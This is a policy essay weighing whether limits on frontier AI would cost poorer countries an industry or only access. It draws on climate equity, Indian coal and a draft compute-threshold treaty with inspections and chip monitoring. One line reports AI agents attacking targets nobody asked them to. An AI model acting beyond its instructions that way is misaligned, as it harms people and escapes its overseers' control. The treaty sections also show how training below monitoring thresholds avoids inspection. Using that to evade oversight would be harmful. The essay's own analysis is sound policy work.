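# Whether AI restraint costs poorer nations development or only access

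## The question, and who can train a frontier model

AI restraint is any agreed or imposed limit on building more capable general AI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are partial steps towards it. Proposals range from a slowdown of a year or two to a halt lasting decades. Supporters worry that people could lose control of such systems or use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. One objection is that a worldwide limit would be unfair to poorer nations (the World Bank's low- and middle-income countries), which did little to create the danger and may need the technology most.

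The complaint is familiar from climate talks, where poorer countries argue that the nations that grew rich on fossil fuels should cut emissions first and pay. The argument fits coal well because dozens of countries run coal plants, and a state utility can buy the boilers and turbines, hire local builders, burn local coal and sell the power to local factories. A ban on new plants therefore takes away something the country could have done for itself. The country loses a production path, meaning the ability to make something and build industry, skills and income on it.

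Only a few companies in a few countries can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. For almost everyone else, a ban on training forbids something they could not do anyway. They stand to lose access, meaning the ability to use systems that others make, whether they buy them, receive them as gifts or download them. Losing access can still hurt, as it does when foreign suppliers stop shipping vaccines to a country that makes none. But it matters whether restraint would deprive a country of access or of an industry, because a supplier can restore access by treaty or contract, and nobody can hand over an industry that way.

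### Training, running and adapting a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. During training, the computer works through trillions of tokens and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer a request.

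Developers measure the scale of training by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which they count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, is the usual unit of computing capacity (hence "H100-equivalent"). It performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that lower rate, one chip would need some 475 years to train this model, and 10,000 chips would need 17 days. Frontier models need far more training compute than this example. Running a model takes much less compute than training it. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer from the example model takes 2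 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second of one chip's arithmetic at the same rate, although several chips would have to share the model because its weights would not fit in one chip's memory. A country can therefore use models that it could never train.

Adaptation lies between the two. Developers change an existing model or tool to suit local languages, data and institutions, often by training it further on a much smaller body of text. They can also leave the weights alone and connect the model to local documents, or put it inside a popular messaging app. Changing the weights requires having them, so open-weight models matter here. Their makers publish the weights, and anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. However, the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a country that wants to run open models at scale needs either its own data centres, full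 of chips that major powers control, or a contract with a commercial cloud provider, often in one of those powers.

### Who makes frontier models

That book is the year's World Development Report, the bank's flagship study. It projects that five American firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will together spend about $775 billion on capital investment in 2026, and compares that sum with the output of whole economies in 2025. Argentina produced $681 billion, Thailand $577 billion, Viet Nam $494 billion, Bangladesh $458 billion, South Africa $427 billion and Pakistan $408 billion. Among the developing countries in the comparison, only Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil produced more than the five firms are projected to spend.

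The comparison makes the entry price look higher than it is. Much of that money pays for data centres that serve customers, and no newcomer has to match five giants at once. The cost of a single machine is a better guide. The World Bank cites an estimate of more than $7 billion for the hardware in Colossus, a supercomputer owned by Elon Musk's company xAI that was the world's most expensive in June 2025. That is about 1.5% of Bangladesh's yearly output, which would be painful to spend, though governments have found as much for dams and power stations. But a dam stays useful for decades, while the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has been growing 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a government that bought a leading machine would have to spend nearly twice as much to buy one a year later.

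Training a frontier model also takes advanced chips and skilled people, which money alone does not secure. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs $220 million or more. Taiwan leads in fabricating chips, and South Korean firms specialise in the memory that goes with them. Skilled people tend to move to places that already have the machines and the capital. Between 2011 and 2024, India had an average net loss of about 200 leading AI researchers and inventors a month, and the United States gained about as many, according to figures the bank takes from the data firm Zeki. India still has the second-largest pool in the data, which exclude China.

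China is an exception to the pattern of rich countries making AI and poorer ones using it. The World Bank counts it as a developing country, but China and the United States are home to most of the leading AI companies. No other developing country has nearly as many.

Several poorer nations earn money from the AI industry without training any large model. About half of the world's exports of products used in building AI systems come from developing countries, chiefly China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. The Democratic Republic of Congo mined 52% of the world's tantalum in 2025, a metal used in the capacitors of advanced chips. Malaysia spent decades assembling and testing chips before a local firm, SkyeChip, launched one of its own design in 2025. A limit on AI that reduced demand for chips would also reduce what these workers and firms produce.

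### Adopting, adapting, advancing

The bank advises developing countries to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local conditions and, later and only in a few cases, advance the technology by building frontier systems themselves. Each step costs more than the last. Adopting has become cheap. The price of processing a million tokens at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. But tools adopted without changes can work poorly. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from high-income countries kept recommending far too many laboratory tests because it had learned those countries' norms. The bank's economists expect adapting to bring the biggest benefits, and they call frontier models unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future.

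Their top rung groups together training a model from scratch and training one at the frontier. Their examples of advancing are Sarvam AI in India, the Falcon models of the United Arab Emirates, and InkubaLM, which the African company Lelapa AI trained directly in five African languages. The makers trained these models from scratch, but that does not put them at the frontier, and InkubaLM is far below it. A country can therefore have a path to producing AI well below the level that worries advocates of restraint, and whether a limit would affect that path depends on where the drafters set the threshold.

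The choice between "own industry or mere access" leaves out the middle rung, which is production that depends on access. The World Bank illustrates it with an imagined software developer in São Paulo who is building an app that identifies crop diseases from photographs. She writes code with the help of Anthropic's Claude, drafts a report with a tool from the French firm Mistral, builds the app on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and rents servers from a cloud provider. She has trained no model and relies on at least three foreign suppliers, but she makes a product, earns an income from it and acquires skills that stay in Brazil. Such work is common. On GitHub, the website where programmers share code, the number of AI projects doubled in three years to more than 206,000 in 2025, and India ranks ahead of every high-income country in the sample except the United States on the bank's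 measure of AI activity there.

For people like her, what a limit restricts matters more than whether one exists. If she has already downloaded a model under an open licence, a ban on training bigger ones doesn't affect her work. Her current worry is that the model will go out of date. The open share of newly released "notable" models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, and the bank warns that countries relying on open models may have to keep replacing obsolete versions with newer ones. A slowdown at the frontier would ease that pressure, because her model would fall behind the best ones more slowly. But rules that made companies stop publishing weights, or that placed heavy legal obligations on anyone who alters a model, would seriously harm her work.

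### A slowdown of a year or two

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if that should prove necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They did not ask the government to slow AI now.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for pacing AI development because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments.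 He ruled out a halt to training. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined principles for American legislation and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’* that he wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors, and to let the government halt work on any model too powerful to contain easily. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

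Governments have responded unevenly. President Trump had already said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that the United States had passed no new law on the matter by early December, though The Business Times judged that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made one more likely. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI in November 2027. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa would take part directly, but most low-income countries would be represented only through the African Union. The Chinese reaction came closest to an equity argument. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the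 Global Times, a state newspaper, whose writers saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global AI governance.

Such a slowdown probably wouldn't set a poor country back much if it only delayed the next models. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries, according to the World Bank. A shortage of frontier models can't explain that gap. The bank's economists suspect that domestic obstacles often hold countries back more than geopolitics does, and about a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular electricity. The delay would do more harm in places like Bangalore, where firms adopt new models quickly.

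Export controls and compliance costs could hurt poorer countries more than the slowdown itself. Amodei pairs pacing with export controls, and backs a bill that would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad. His target is China, but buyers elsewhere might also find chips harder to get. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", Ya Libnan reports, because large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that the makers of small custom models cannot. He had American companies in mind, but his point would apply with more force to a start-up in Nairobi if the rules reached beyond frontier developers. Amodei, however, addresses his proposals to frontier AI.

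### A cap, and a halt of decades

Under a cap on training scale, governments would fix a ceiling in FLOP, and anyone could train below it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI came near the idea on 30 November when they argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but they meant a limit on what a system can do, which is much harder to measure than the computation used to train it. Countries could still adopt and adapt models and train modest national ones, but they could no longer hope to reach the frontier through scale. If companies that had already passed the ceiling kept their models, the cap would also involve grandfathering, because those companies would keep what latecomers were forbidden to build. Of the three forms of restraint, a cap most resembles the coal dispute.

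Some people also support a halt lasting decades. Axios reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. A halt on general AI would leave existing models in use, along with narrow AI, the tools that people build for one task such as forecasting rain. Poorer nations still have years of work to do in adopting and adapting both. But they would miss whatever benefits better models might have brought, which could be large for a country short of doctors and engineers. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, waiting for those cures would harm poorer nations far more than lacking a frontier model of their own, and rich countries would be waiting too.

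## Coal in India and the climate equity argument

Diplomats and campaigners have made the climate equity argument, the poorer countries' complaint, in many forms since about 1990, but most versions rest on four premises.

1. The atmosphere can take only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before the climate becomes dangerous, and rich countries have already used far more than their share of that room.
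2. Poorer countries need much more energy if their people are to escape poverty.
3. They could produce that energy as the rich countries did, by burning coal, if nobody stopped them.
4. Rich countries have more money and technology with which to cut emissions and to help others do so.

The conclusion of the climate equity argument is that rich countries should cut emissions first and pay for much of the switch to clean energy elsewhere, and that poorer countries should not have to accept limits that keep them poor.

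Parts of the argument can hold even if others fail. The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), separated principles that depend on fault from principles that don't. Premise 1 depends on fault, so someone who doubts that Victorian mill owners can be to blame for a danger they knew nothing about may reject it and still think that rich countries should pay, because they can afford to and others can't. Premise 3 matters most for the comparison with AI. If it is false for some country, that country may still need energy and deserve help, but a limit on coal has not deprived it of a production path.

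### A right to develop, and a duty to go first

The earliest legal source is the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986). According to the United Nations' history of the declaration, 146 states voted for it and only the United States voted against. Article 1 gives every person and all peoples a right to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" development. A country that gets its electricity or medicines from abroad may enjoy development without contributing much to it, so the wording gives some support to the view that access is not enough. The same article affirms the right of peoples to full sovereignty over their natural resources, which for India include a great deal of coal. But the declaration is not a binding treaty, and the right to development does not include a right to use any particular fuel.

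In the preamble to the United Nations climate convention (1992), a binding treaty, governments accepted that most past and current emissions had come from developed countries and that energy use in developing countries would have to grow. Article 3 refers to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", a phrase negotiators have argued over ever since. Under this article, every country has a duty to protect the climate, but how much it must do depends on its part in the problem and its means, and developed countries should take the lead.

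In Article 4, rich countries promised new money to cover the agreed "full incremental costs" of measures in poorer ones, meaning the extra cost of the cleaner choice. If a coal plant cost $100 million and a clean equivalent cost $130 million, the incremental cost would be $30 million. Under the article, how far poorer countries carry out their commitments depends on whether that money and technology arrive, and development and the eradication of poverty are their "first and overriding priorities". The convention set no amounts, which is one reason the quarrel has lasted, but its norms still narrow the choices for sharing the burden. *Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation*, a 2009 article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, tested five burden-sharing principles against those norms and found that only two passed, both of which would require very deep cuts in emissions.

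The treaty also distinguishes between having a technology and being able to make it. It requires rich countries to promote "the transfer of, or access to" clean technologies and to support poorer countries' own capacities. A government that sells solar panels to Kenya meets the first duty but does little for the second unless Kenyans also learn to build the panels, or at least to maintain them.

### Whose share of the atmosphere?

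Neither document explains how to work out a fair share. Agarwal and Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, proposed a method in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They were angry about a report from the World Resources Institute (WRI), an American research group, that ranked India as the fifth-largest contributor of greenhouse gases. They accepted the report's emissions data for the sake of argument but objected to WRI's arithmetic.

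The world then emitted 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Oceans and vegetation absorbed 17,500 million tonnes of it, and the other 13,600 million stayed in the air. WRI in effect credited each country with a part of the natural absorption in proportion to what it emitted, so the largest polluters received the largest allowances. Agarwal and Narain divided the absorption by population instead. Their percentages give the following results, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year:

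| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 16.2% | 4.7% |
| Emissions | about 1,050 | about 4,550 |
| Allowance under WRI's method | 604 | 2,519 |
| Allowance with equal shares per head | about 2,835 | about 830 |

With equal shares, India used little more than a third of its allowance, and the United States used more than five times its own. Agarwal and Narain concluded that India was not to blame for any of the build-up. They also wanted countries to trade their allowances, so that high emitters would have to pay low emitters. Across all greenhouse gases, their method raised the developed countries' share of responsibility from 52.6% to 67%, according to India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*.

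WRI's method is still open to the objection that it is a form of grandfathering, since it turns past use into a right to future use. Its calculation has also aged badly, because it treats natural absorption as a yearly allowance that people can safely emit for ever. Climate scientists now work with a cumulative total. An essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) describes a single carbon budget for all nations and all foreseeable generations, so any tonne one country emits is unavailable to the others and to later generations. This makes premise 1 stronger, because rich countries' past emissions used up something that cannot be restored on any useful timescale. It also makes the conclusion harder to put into practice. *Emissions sufficientarianism* puts the remaining budget at 1,150 billion tonnes, which the world would use up in less than thirty years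 at current rates. An equal share of that would not let India follow the path that Britain or the United States took.

### Subsistence and luxury

Agarwal and Narain had complained that WRI lumped together the "survival emissions" of poor people, such as methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field, and the "luxury emissions" of people with cars. Shue developed this distinction into a theory that gives priority to emissions people need for survival or a decent life. He argued that cutting emissions wherever it costs least, as economists often recommend, may mean cutting the emissions of people who can barely pay for energy. A carbon price that a tourist hardly notices on an air ticket could stop a poor family from running an electric light.

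*After You* (Shue, 1994) describes rich countries as asking poor people to live at an economic level far below what others had already reached, and below what the poor could sustain for a time "with their own resources". Shue thought that no people in recorded history had chosen to do this. He argued that if the world's emissions must stop growing while those of the poor rise, those of the rich have to fall by at least as much.

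Shue's distinction justifies less than governments sometimes claim. It applies to people's needs, whereas treaties apply to states, and an Indian coal plant supplies village pumps and air-conditioned malls through the same wires. An emission also stops being a subsistence emission once a cleaner source can meet the same need at a reasonable cost. Even a right to emit doesn't always exempt someone from paying for the damage. A middle-class family in Delhi may need some coal power to live decently and still be able to contribute to flood defences in Bangladesh.

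### What India gets from coal

India is a good case for the argument because it has nearly everything a country needs to run on coal. Its mines produced 1,047.5 million tonnes in the financial year ending March 2025, according to the Financial Express's *How hydropower decline is reinforcing coal’s role as India’s flexible power source* (2026). The state-owned Bharat Heavy Electricals makes boilers and turbines, and state-owned lenders finance power stations.

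Coal generated nearly 75% of India's electricity in 2024 (Climate Analytics, *What is India's pathway to limit global warming to 1.5°C?*). In 2025, fossil fuels, almost all of them coal, supplied 73% (GreentechLead, *India Becomes Fourth Largest Clean Electricity Generator in 2025*). Coal's share was 69% in June 2026 (IANS, 2026, *Renewables hit record high, coal's share in India's power mix falls*) and about 66% from July to September, the most recent figure (Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, cited in Das, 2026, *India’s renewable power generation crosses 100 billion units in a quarter*). Part of the fall since 2024 is seasonal, since wind power peaks with the monsoon.

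Even so, the average Indian emits little. In 2024 India had 18% of the world's people but produced 8% of the carbon dioxide from energy, according to Carbon Brief's *India’s power-sector CO2 falls for only second time in half a century*. That is less than half the world average per person. The average Indian emits about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels a year, compared with 5 or 6 for a resident of the European Union and 14 for an American. If Indians emitted as much per person as Americans, India would produce about 20 billion tonnes a year, more than half of current world emissions. India already accounted for nearly two-fifths of the rise in the world's energy emissions after 2019, Carbon Brief found.

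Coal also provides wages and public money. Coal India, the state mining company, employs more than 200,000 people directly, and its contractors employ many others. Royalties and taxes on coal bring several billion dollars a year to the central government and to states such as Jharkhand, Odisha and Chhattisgarh, which have few other industries of that size. Freight charges on coal help the railways keep passenger fares low. If India imported the same electricity, consumers would still have power, but miners would lose their wages and the states would lose their coal revenue.

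### "Phase out" becomes "phase down"

These interests became public at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021. The draft agreement on the last day called on countries to speed up the "phase-out" of unabated coal power, meaning plants that do not capture their carbon dioxide. India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, asked for "phase down" instead, arguing that developing countries still had to deal with poverty and were entitled to a fair share of the carbon budget. The other delegations accepted the change to save the deal.

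The Marshall Islands and Fiji, which are threatened by rising seas, protested against the change. They are also developing countries, so premise 2 alone does not determine which poorer nations equity favours. India had a stronger case in complaining that the draft singled out coal, which India depends on, and included no similar cut in oil and gas, which rich countries rely on more. At the next year's conference in Egypt, Indian negotiators proposed phasing down all fossil fuels.

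A phase-down may also differ less from a phase-out than the dispute suggests. Gillispie, in *The Struggle for (Cleaner) Power*, points out that China and Japan also favoured a phase-down, and that either policy could lead to a similar result on a similar timetable if governments measure progress in an agreed way. Without agreed measures, a phase-down can mean almost any reduction in coal use.

### Can any country burn coal?

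Premise 3 is true of India but not of every poor country, although people often state it as though it applied to all of them. Bangladesh produces little coal. Chinese contractors built its large plant at Payra with Chinese loans, and the plant burns coal from Indonesia. In June 2023 it stopped for about three weeks because Bangladesh was short of dollars to pay for fuel. A plant like that gives a country jobs and electricity, but the country depends on foreigners for the plant's design, finance and coal.

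Suppliers can also withdraw from coal projects. In September 2021 President Xi Jinping announced that China would build no new coal plants abroad. Japan and South Korea, the other large backers of such projects, had agreed to restrict public finance for them earlier that year. No treaty forbade Bangladesh or Kenya to build coal plants, but both now had fewer builders and lenders available. Some governments have dropped plans for coal plants for their own reasons. Latin America had no proposed coal plants left after Brazil and Honduras abandoned their last proposals in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Global coal capacity grows 3.5% while generation falls 0.6% in 2025*.

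Even India relied on access to foreign technology at first. Bharat Heavy Electricals learned to make its larger and more efficient generating units under licence from European firms, including Siemens. India could build an industry from that access because it had engineers, a big home market and several decades in which to learn. A country with its own coal mines needs a foreign builder only once for each plant, and can then run the plant for forty years without the builder's approval. Bangladesh's Payra plant burns imported coal, so it needs a new shipment every few days.

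Countries therefore don't divide neatly into producers and buyers of coal power. The equity argument requires only that a country objecting to a restriction could have produced the restricted technology itself, or learned to. That is true of India and coal power, and of South Africa, Indonesia and Viet Nam. Chad could produce coal power only with a lot of outside help, so a coal ban would mainly take away its chance of someday buying a power station.

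### Cheap solar power

In *After You*, Shue noted that switching to a source such as solar power could resolve the conflict by letting people have growth without the emissions. He set the possibility aside only because politicians did not take it seriously. In a later article, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, he accepted that clean energy can now be as affordable and accessible as fossil fuel, though he still saw tensions between development and climate policy.

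India has taken up solar power at a lower income level than China did. Solar reached 5% of India's generation when income was about $9,000 a head, adjusted for the cost of living, compared with about $23,000 in China, according to *India’s electrotech fast-track* by Ember, an energy think tank that favours clean power. Kingsmill Bond, an Ember strategist, told Bloomberg that the old route through fossil fuels is "no longer inevitable" for emerging economies, Firstpost reported.

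The generation figures partly support him. India's fossil-fuel generation fell by 3.3% in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). But CREA estimates in CarbonCopy's *Clean Energy Growth Cuts India’s Coal Power Generation by 3% in 2025* that growth in clean power explains only 44% of the fall in coal power. Mild weather and slower growth in demand account for the rest. A longer comparison is more convincing. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, demand rose by 7% but coal power did not grow, the first time in more than half a century that it had gone two years without growth, according to The New Indian Express' *India’s coal power sees no growth over two years* (2026). Then a heatwave and a weak monsoon arrived. In June 2026 coal plants produced more than in any month since November 2023, the Financial Express reported, and in July they produced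 12.8% more than a year earlier, according to IANS.

The main difficulty is meeting evening demand without coal. In May 2026 demand peaked at 270.8 gigawatts in daylight and at 253.3 gigawatts outside solar hours. India had 7.5 gigawatt-hours of batteries in operation this year, enough to meet that second peak for less than two minutes. It has invited bids for around 272 gigawatt-hours, which would last a little over an hour. No grid would rely on batteries alone, but with so little storage India still depends heavily on coal after sunset. Storage may grow fast, because battery costs fell by 20% in 2024 and another 45% in 2025, according to Ember.

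Indian officials answer the solar argument mainly by citing reliability and money. Climate Analytics found that the government's latest plan for the grid keeps coal as a backup. The government also aims to add 100 gigawatts of coal capacity over seven years. India's Paris Agreement targets for 2035 also leave room for coal. According to Indian PSU's *India’s Power Sector Nears a Turning Point in Energy Transition*, they did not reflect how far clean power might slow the country's emissions. A solar farm costs little to run but needs almost all its capital at the start, which is harder to finance in poorer countries, where borrowers pay higher interest. When rich countries agreed in Baku in 2024 to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, the Indian delegate Chandni Raina objected that the sum was far too small. Sunita Narain, who wrote the 1991 pamphlet with Agarwal, said in 2026 that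 the task is "not to replace coal, but to displace it". She now argues for running existing coal plants more flexibly to make room for renewables.

The case for keeping old coal plants is stronger than the case for building new ones. CREA's *India Power Sector Review 2025* (2026) warned that if India finished the 36 gigawatts of coal plants then under construction, its plants could be idle so often that their owners would face financial distress and customers would pay too much. CREA campaigns for clean air, and the hot summer of 2026 gives some reason to doubt that coal plants will be idle so soon. But a new plant should last forty years, and batteries have become much cheaper over the past two years.

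Cheap solar power changes what a limit on coal would cost India. In 1991 a limit would have cost nearly the full value of the lost electricity, because India had no affordable substitute. Now it would cost the difference between coal and the best affordable substitute, plus the mining wages and royalties that the substitute does not replace. India would also exchange one kind of dependence for another, since China makes most of the world's solar wafers, the thin slices of silicon used to make solar cells. However, panels already installed would keep working if the supplier stopped shipping.

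### What another case must share with coal

A limit on some other technology raises the same complaint only so far as it resembles coal in these respects:

- **Early users have left less for latecomers.** It isn't enough that they got rich first. Britain's emissions reduce the room for India's, but Britain's early railways did not reduce the number of railways that India could build.
- **The country could have made the thing itself**, or could have learned to within a reasonable time. If it would have had to buy from abroad in any case, it has lost only access.
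- **People need it to escape poverty, and nothing affordable does the job as well.** The loss shrinks as substitutes improve, and it has to be measured against what people can actually get, including after dark.
- **Making it brings benefits that the finished product does not.** For coal these are the miners' wages, the royalties and the engineering skills, and a cheap replacement for the electricity leaves them unpaid.
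- **Those who gained first can make good the loss.** They need the money, and there must also be something worth paying for, such as solar farms, batteries and retraining for miners. Where no substitute exists, a rich country can compensate a poorer one for waiting, but it cannot give it another way to develop.

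## A draft AI treaty applied to models from India, Latin America and Africa

India could build its own coal plants and Chad could not, so the same limit on coal would deprive them of different things. Asking the same question about AI requires a limit precise enough to compare with real models, and few proposals include one. An exception is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty with numbers that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and fear that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) would lead to human extinction. They do not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, and they call its numbers best guesses.

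### Thresholds, inspectors and the council

The draft regulates training runs by the number of operations they use. Below 10²² FLOP, a developer may train a model without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs written approval before starting, and above 10²⁴ the treaty bans training. The ceiling for further training of a finished model is lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Any training of a model that predates the treaty counts as further training, so this ceiling covers most adaptation of today's open-weight models.

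Before the run starts, the developer's government must report all the training code and data, and the expected compute, to the treaty's technical body. Inspectors from the United States and China then check at the data centre that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Either country may refuse approval or demand changes. An Indian company would therefore have to show its data to officials from China, whose soldiers fought India's in the Himalayas in 2020, and wait for their approval. The inspectors could not take the data away, but Article IV sets no standard for refusals. A government that objected would take its complaint to the treaty's Executive Council.

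The United States and China are the council's only initial members. The council acts only when its members agree. Each member can veto the technical body's decisions, and together they can amend the treaty for everyone. Other countries may recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the division that classifies research. The council could admit more members, but Scher and colleagues expect them to be states with significant power or leverage over AI, which rules out most low-income countries. Council members fund the regular budget, so poorer nations would not have to pay for it.

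Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that most frontier development takes place in the two countries, that no treaty could work without both, and that a small council can respond quickly when the technology changes. They also think neither power would trust anyone else's inspections. These are good reasons to let both powers inspect, but weaker reasons to let either one block a mid-sized Indian training run that breaks no rule, since the technical body could make that decision.

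The treaty would also control chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared facility, where inspectors, cameras and power monitoring would show whether anyone was training a forbidden model. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models, but operators would have to switch off any cluster whose activity the technical body could not verify.

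### Research limits and exemptions

A ceiling on compute alone would not limit AI ability for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would greatly improve general models or make them much cheaper to train, as well as research on training across scattered computers and on better AI chips. Member states may not fund, teach or publish any of this work that the technical body classes as prohibited.

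This part of the treaty could hurt some poorer countries more than the ceiling does. A university in Nairobi with a few dozen chips has a strong reason to look for training methods that need less compute, since they are its best chance of building a competitive model. The treaty has to suppress those methods because anyone else could use them.

Chip-making raises a similar problem. Washington and Beijing would both have to approve any sale of equipment for making AI chips, even between member states, and would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Malaysian firms, which have begun to design chips, could not design a more efficient AI chip. Malaysia would then lose a production path in the full sense, even though it trains no frontier models.

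The draft treaty restricts narrow AI much less. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and similar applications may continue if it does not advance general abilities. The technical body may also exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that its director considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, though either council member could veto an exemption.

These rules would pose little difficulty for a tool that reads retinal scans, but a chatbot that advises farmers in Hausa is harder to classify. Its purpose is narrow, but to understand a farmer's question it needs much of the general language ability that the treaty restricts. Its makers would probably be safest adapting an existing model with fewer than 10²² operations, which would need no exemption.

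### Inside and outside the treaty

The preamble includes the phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, and Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In an early stage of their plan, countries would pool resources so that each could benefit without paying for an independent programme. The treaty's articles don't require any of this. The draft has no fund for poorer members and doesn't oblige anyone to supply them with models or chips. The climate convention at least included a promise to pay the incremental costs, and the ozone treaty backed its offers to poorer members with money.

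The main inducement to join is permission to buy AI chips, since the technical body would normally approve sales to members and refuse sales to everyone else. For some members that could be an improvement, because American export controls on chips have covered dozens of countries. Countries outside the treaty could still rent monitored chips in member states, but the notes to Article VI raise the possibility of ending that too, and of cutting outsiders off from AI models that companies offer over the internet. A country that stayed out to protect its right to produce AI might then lose access to AI produced in other countries.

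Members may also take "protective actions" against any state that tries to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined the treaty. These begin with measures such as sanctions and extend, as a last resort, to sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Under Article II, an unauthorised training run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Suppose that India stayed out and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than the 3 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that is not thought capable of destroying humanity. India's run would still count as such an attempt, although any response would have to be necessary and proportionate.

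India might well stay out of the AI treaty. It has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons but requires all other members to renounce them. Indian governments have long called that treaty discriminatory.

### What 16 chips can do

Below the monitoring limit, a laboratory could work without inspectors. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the treaty uses as its standard. If 16 of them run at half that speed, they perform:

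16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At this rate the cluster reaches 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁴ in about four years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume an 8-bit format, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Using this format saves time but does not raise the allowance, because the treaty counts every operation in the format used.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, a sum many universities in middle-income countries could raise. With 10²² operations, a laboratory could train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 560 billion tokens. ICTworks' *Small Models and Smartphones Beat Sovereign AI GPU Clusters*, an opinion piece on technology for development, claims that a model of that size can beat a 70-billion-parameter model at specific tasks if it is trained on focused, high-quality text. It suggests using such models for tuberculosis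 triage and advice to farmers. A government that built only models this small might never need an inspector's approval.

The same cluster could also run much larger models than it could train. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of the top open models take up around 1,000 gigabytes, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A health ministry could therefore run one of the best open models on its own premises, without monitoring. To serve a whole country, it would need a larger, declared facility, which the treaty allows.

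### Which models would need approval?

The estimates below use the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Several recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimates count only these "active" parameters. The estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | If trained under the treaty |
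|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM (Africa) | 0.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | Free |
| Tamil-800M (India) | 0.65 billion | 4 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | Free |
| SEA-LION 7B (Southeast Asia) | 7 billion | 980 billion | 4.1 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Sarvam-1 (India) | 2 billion | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| SEA-LION v3 70B, further training of Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | Needs approval |
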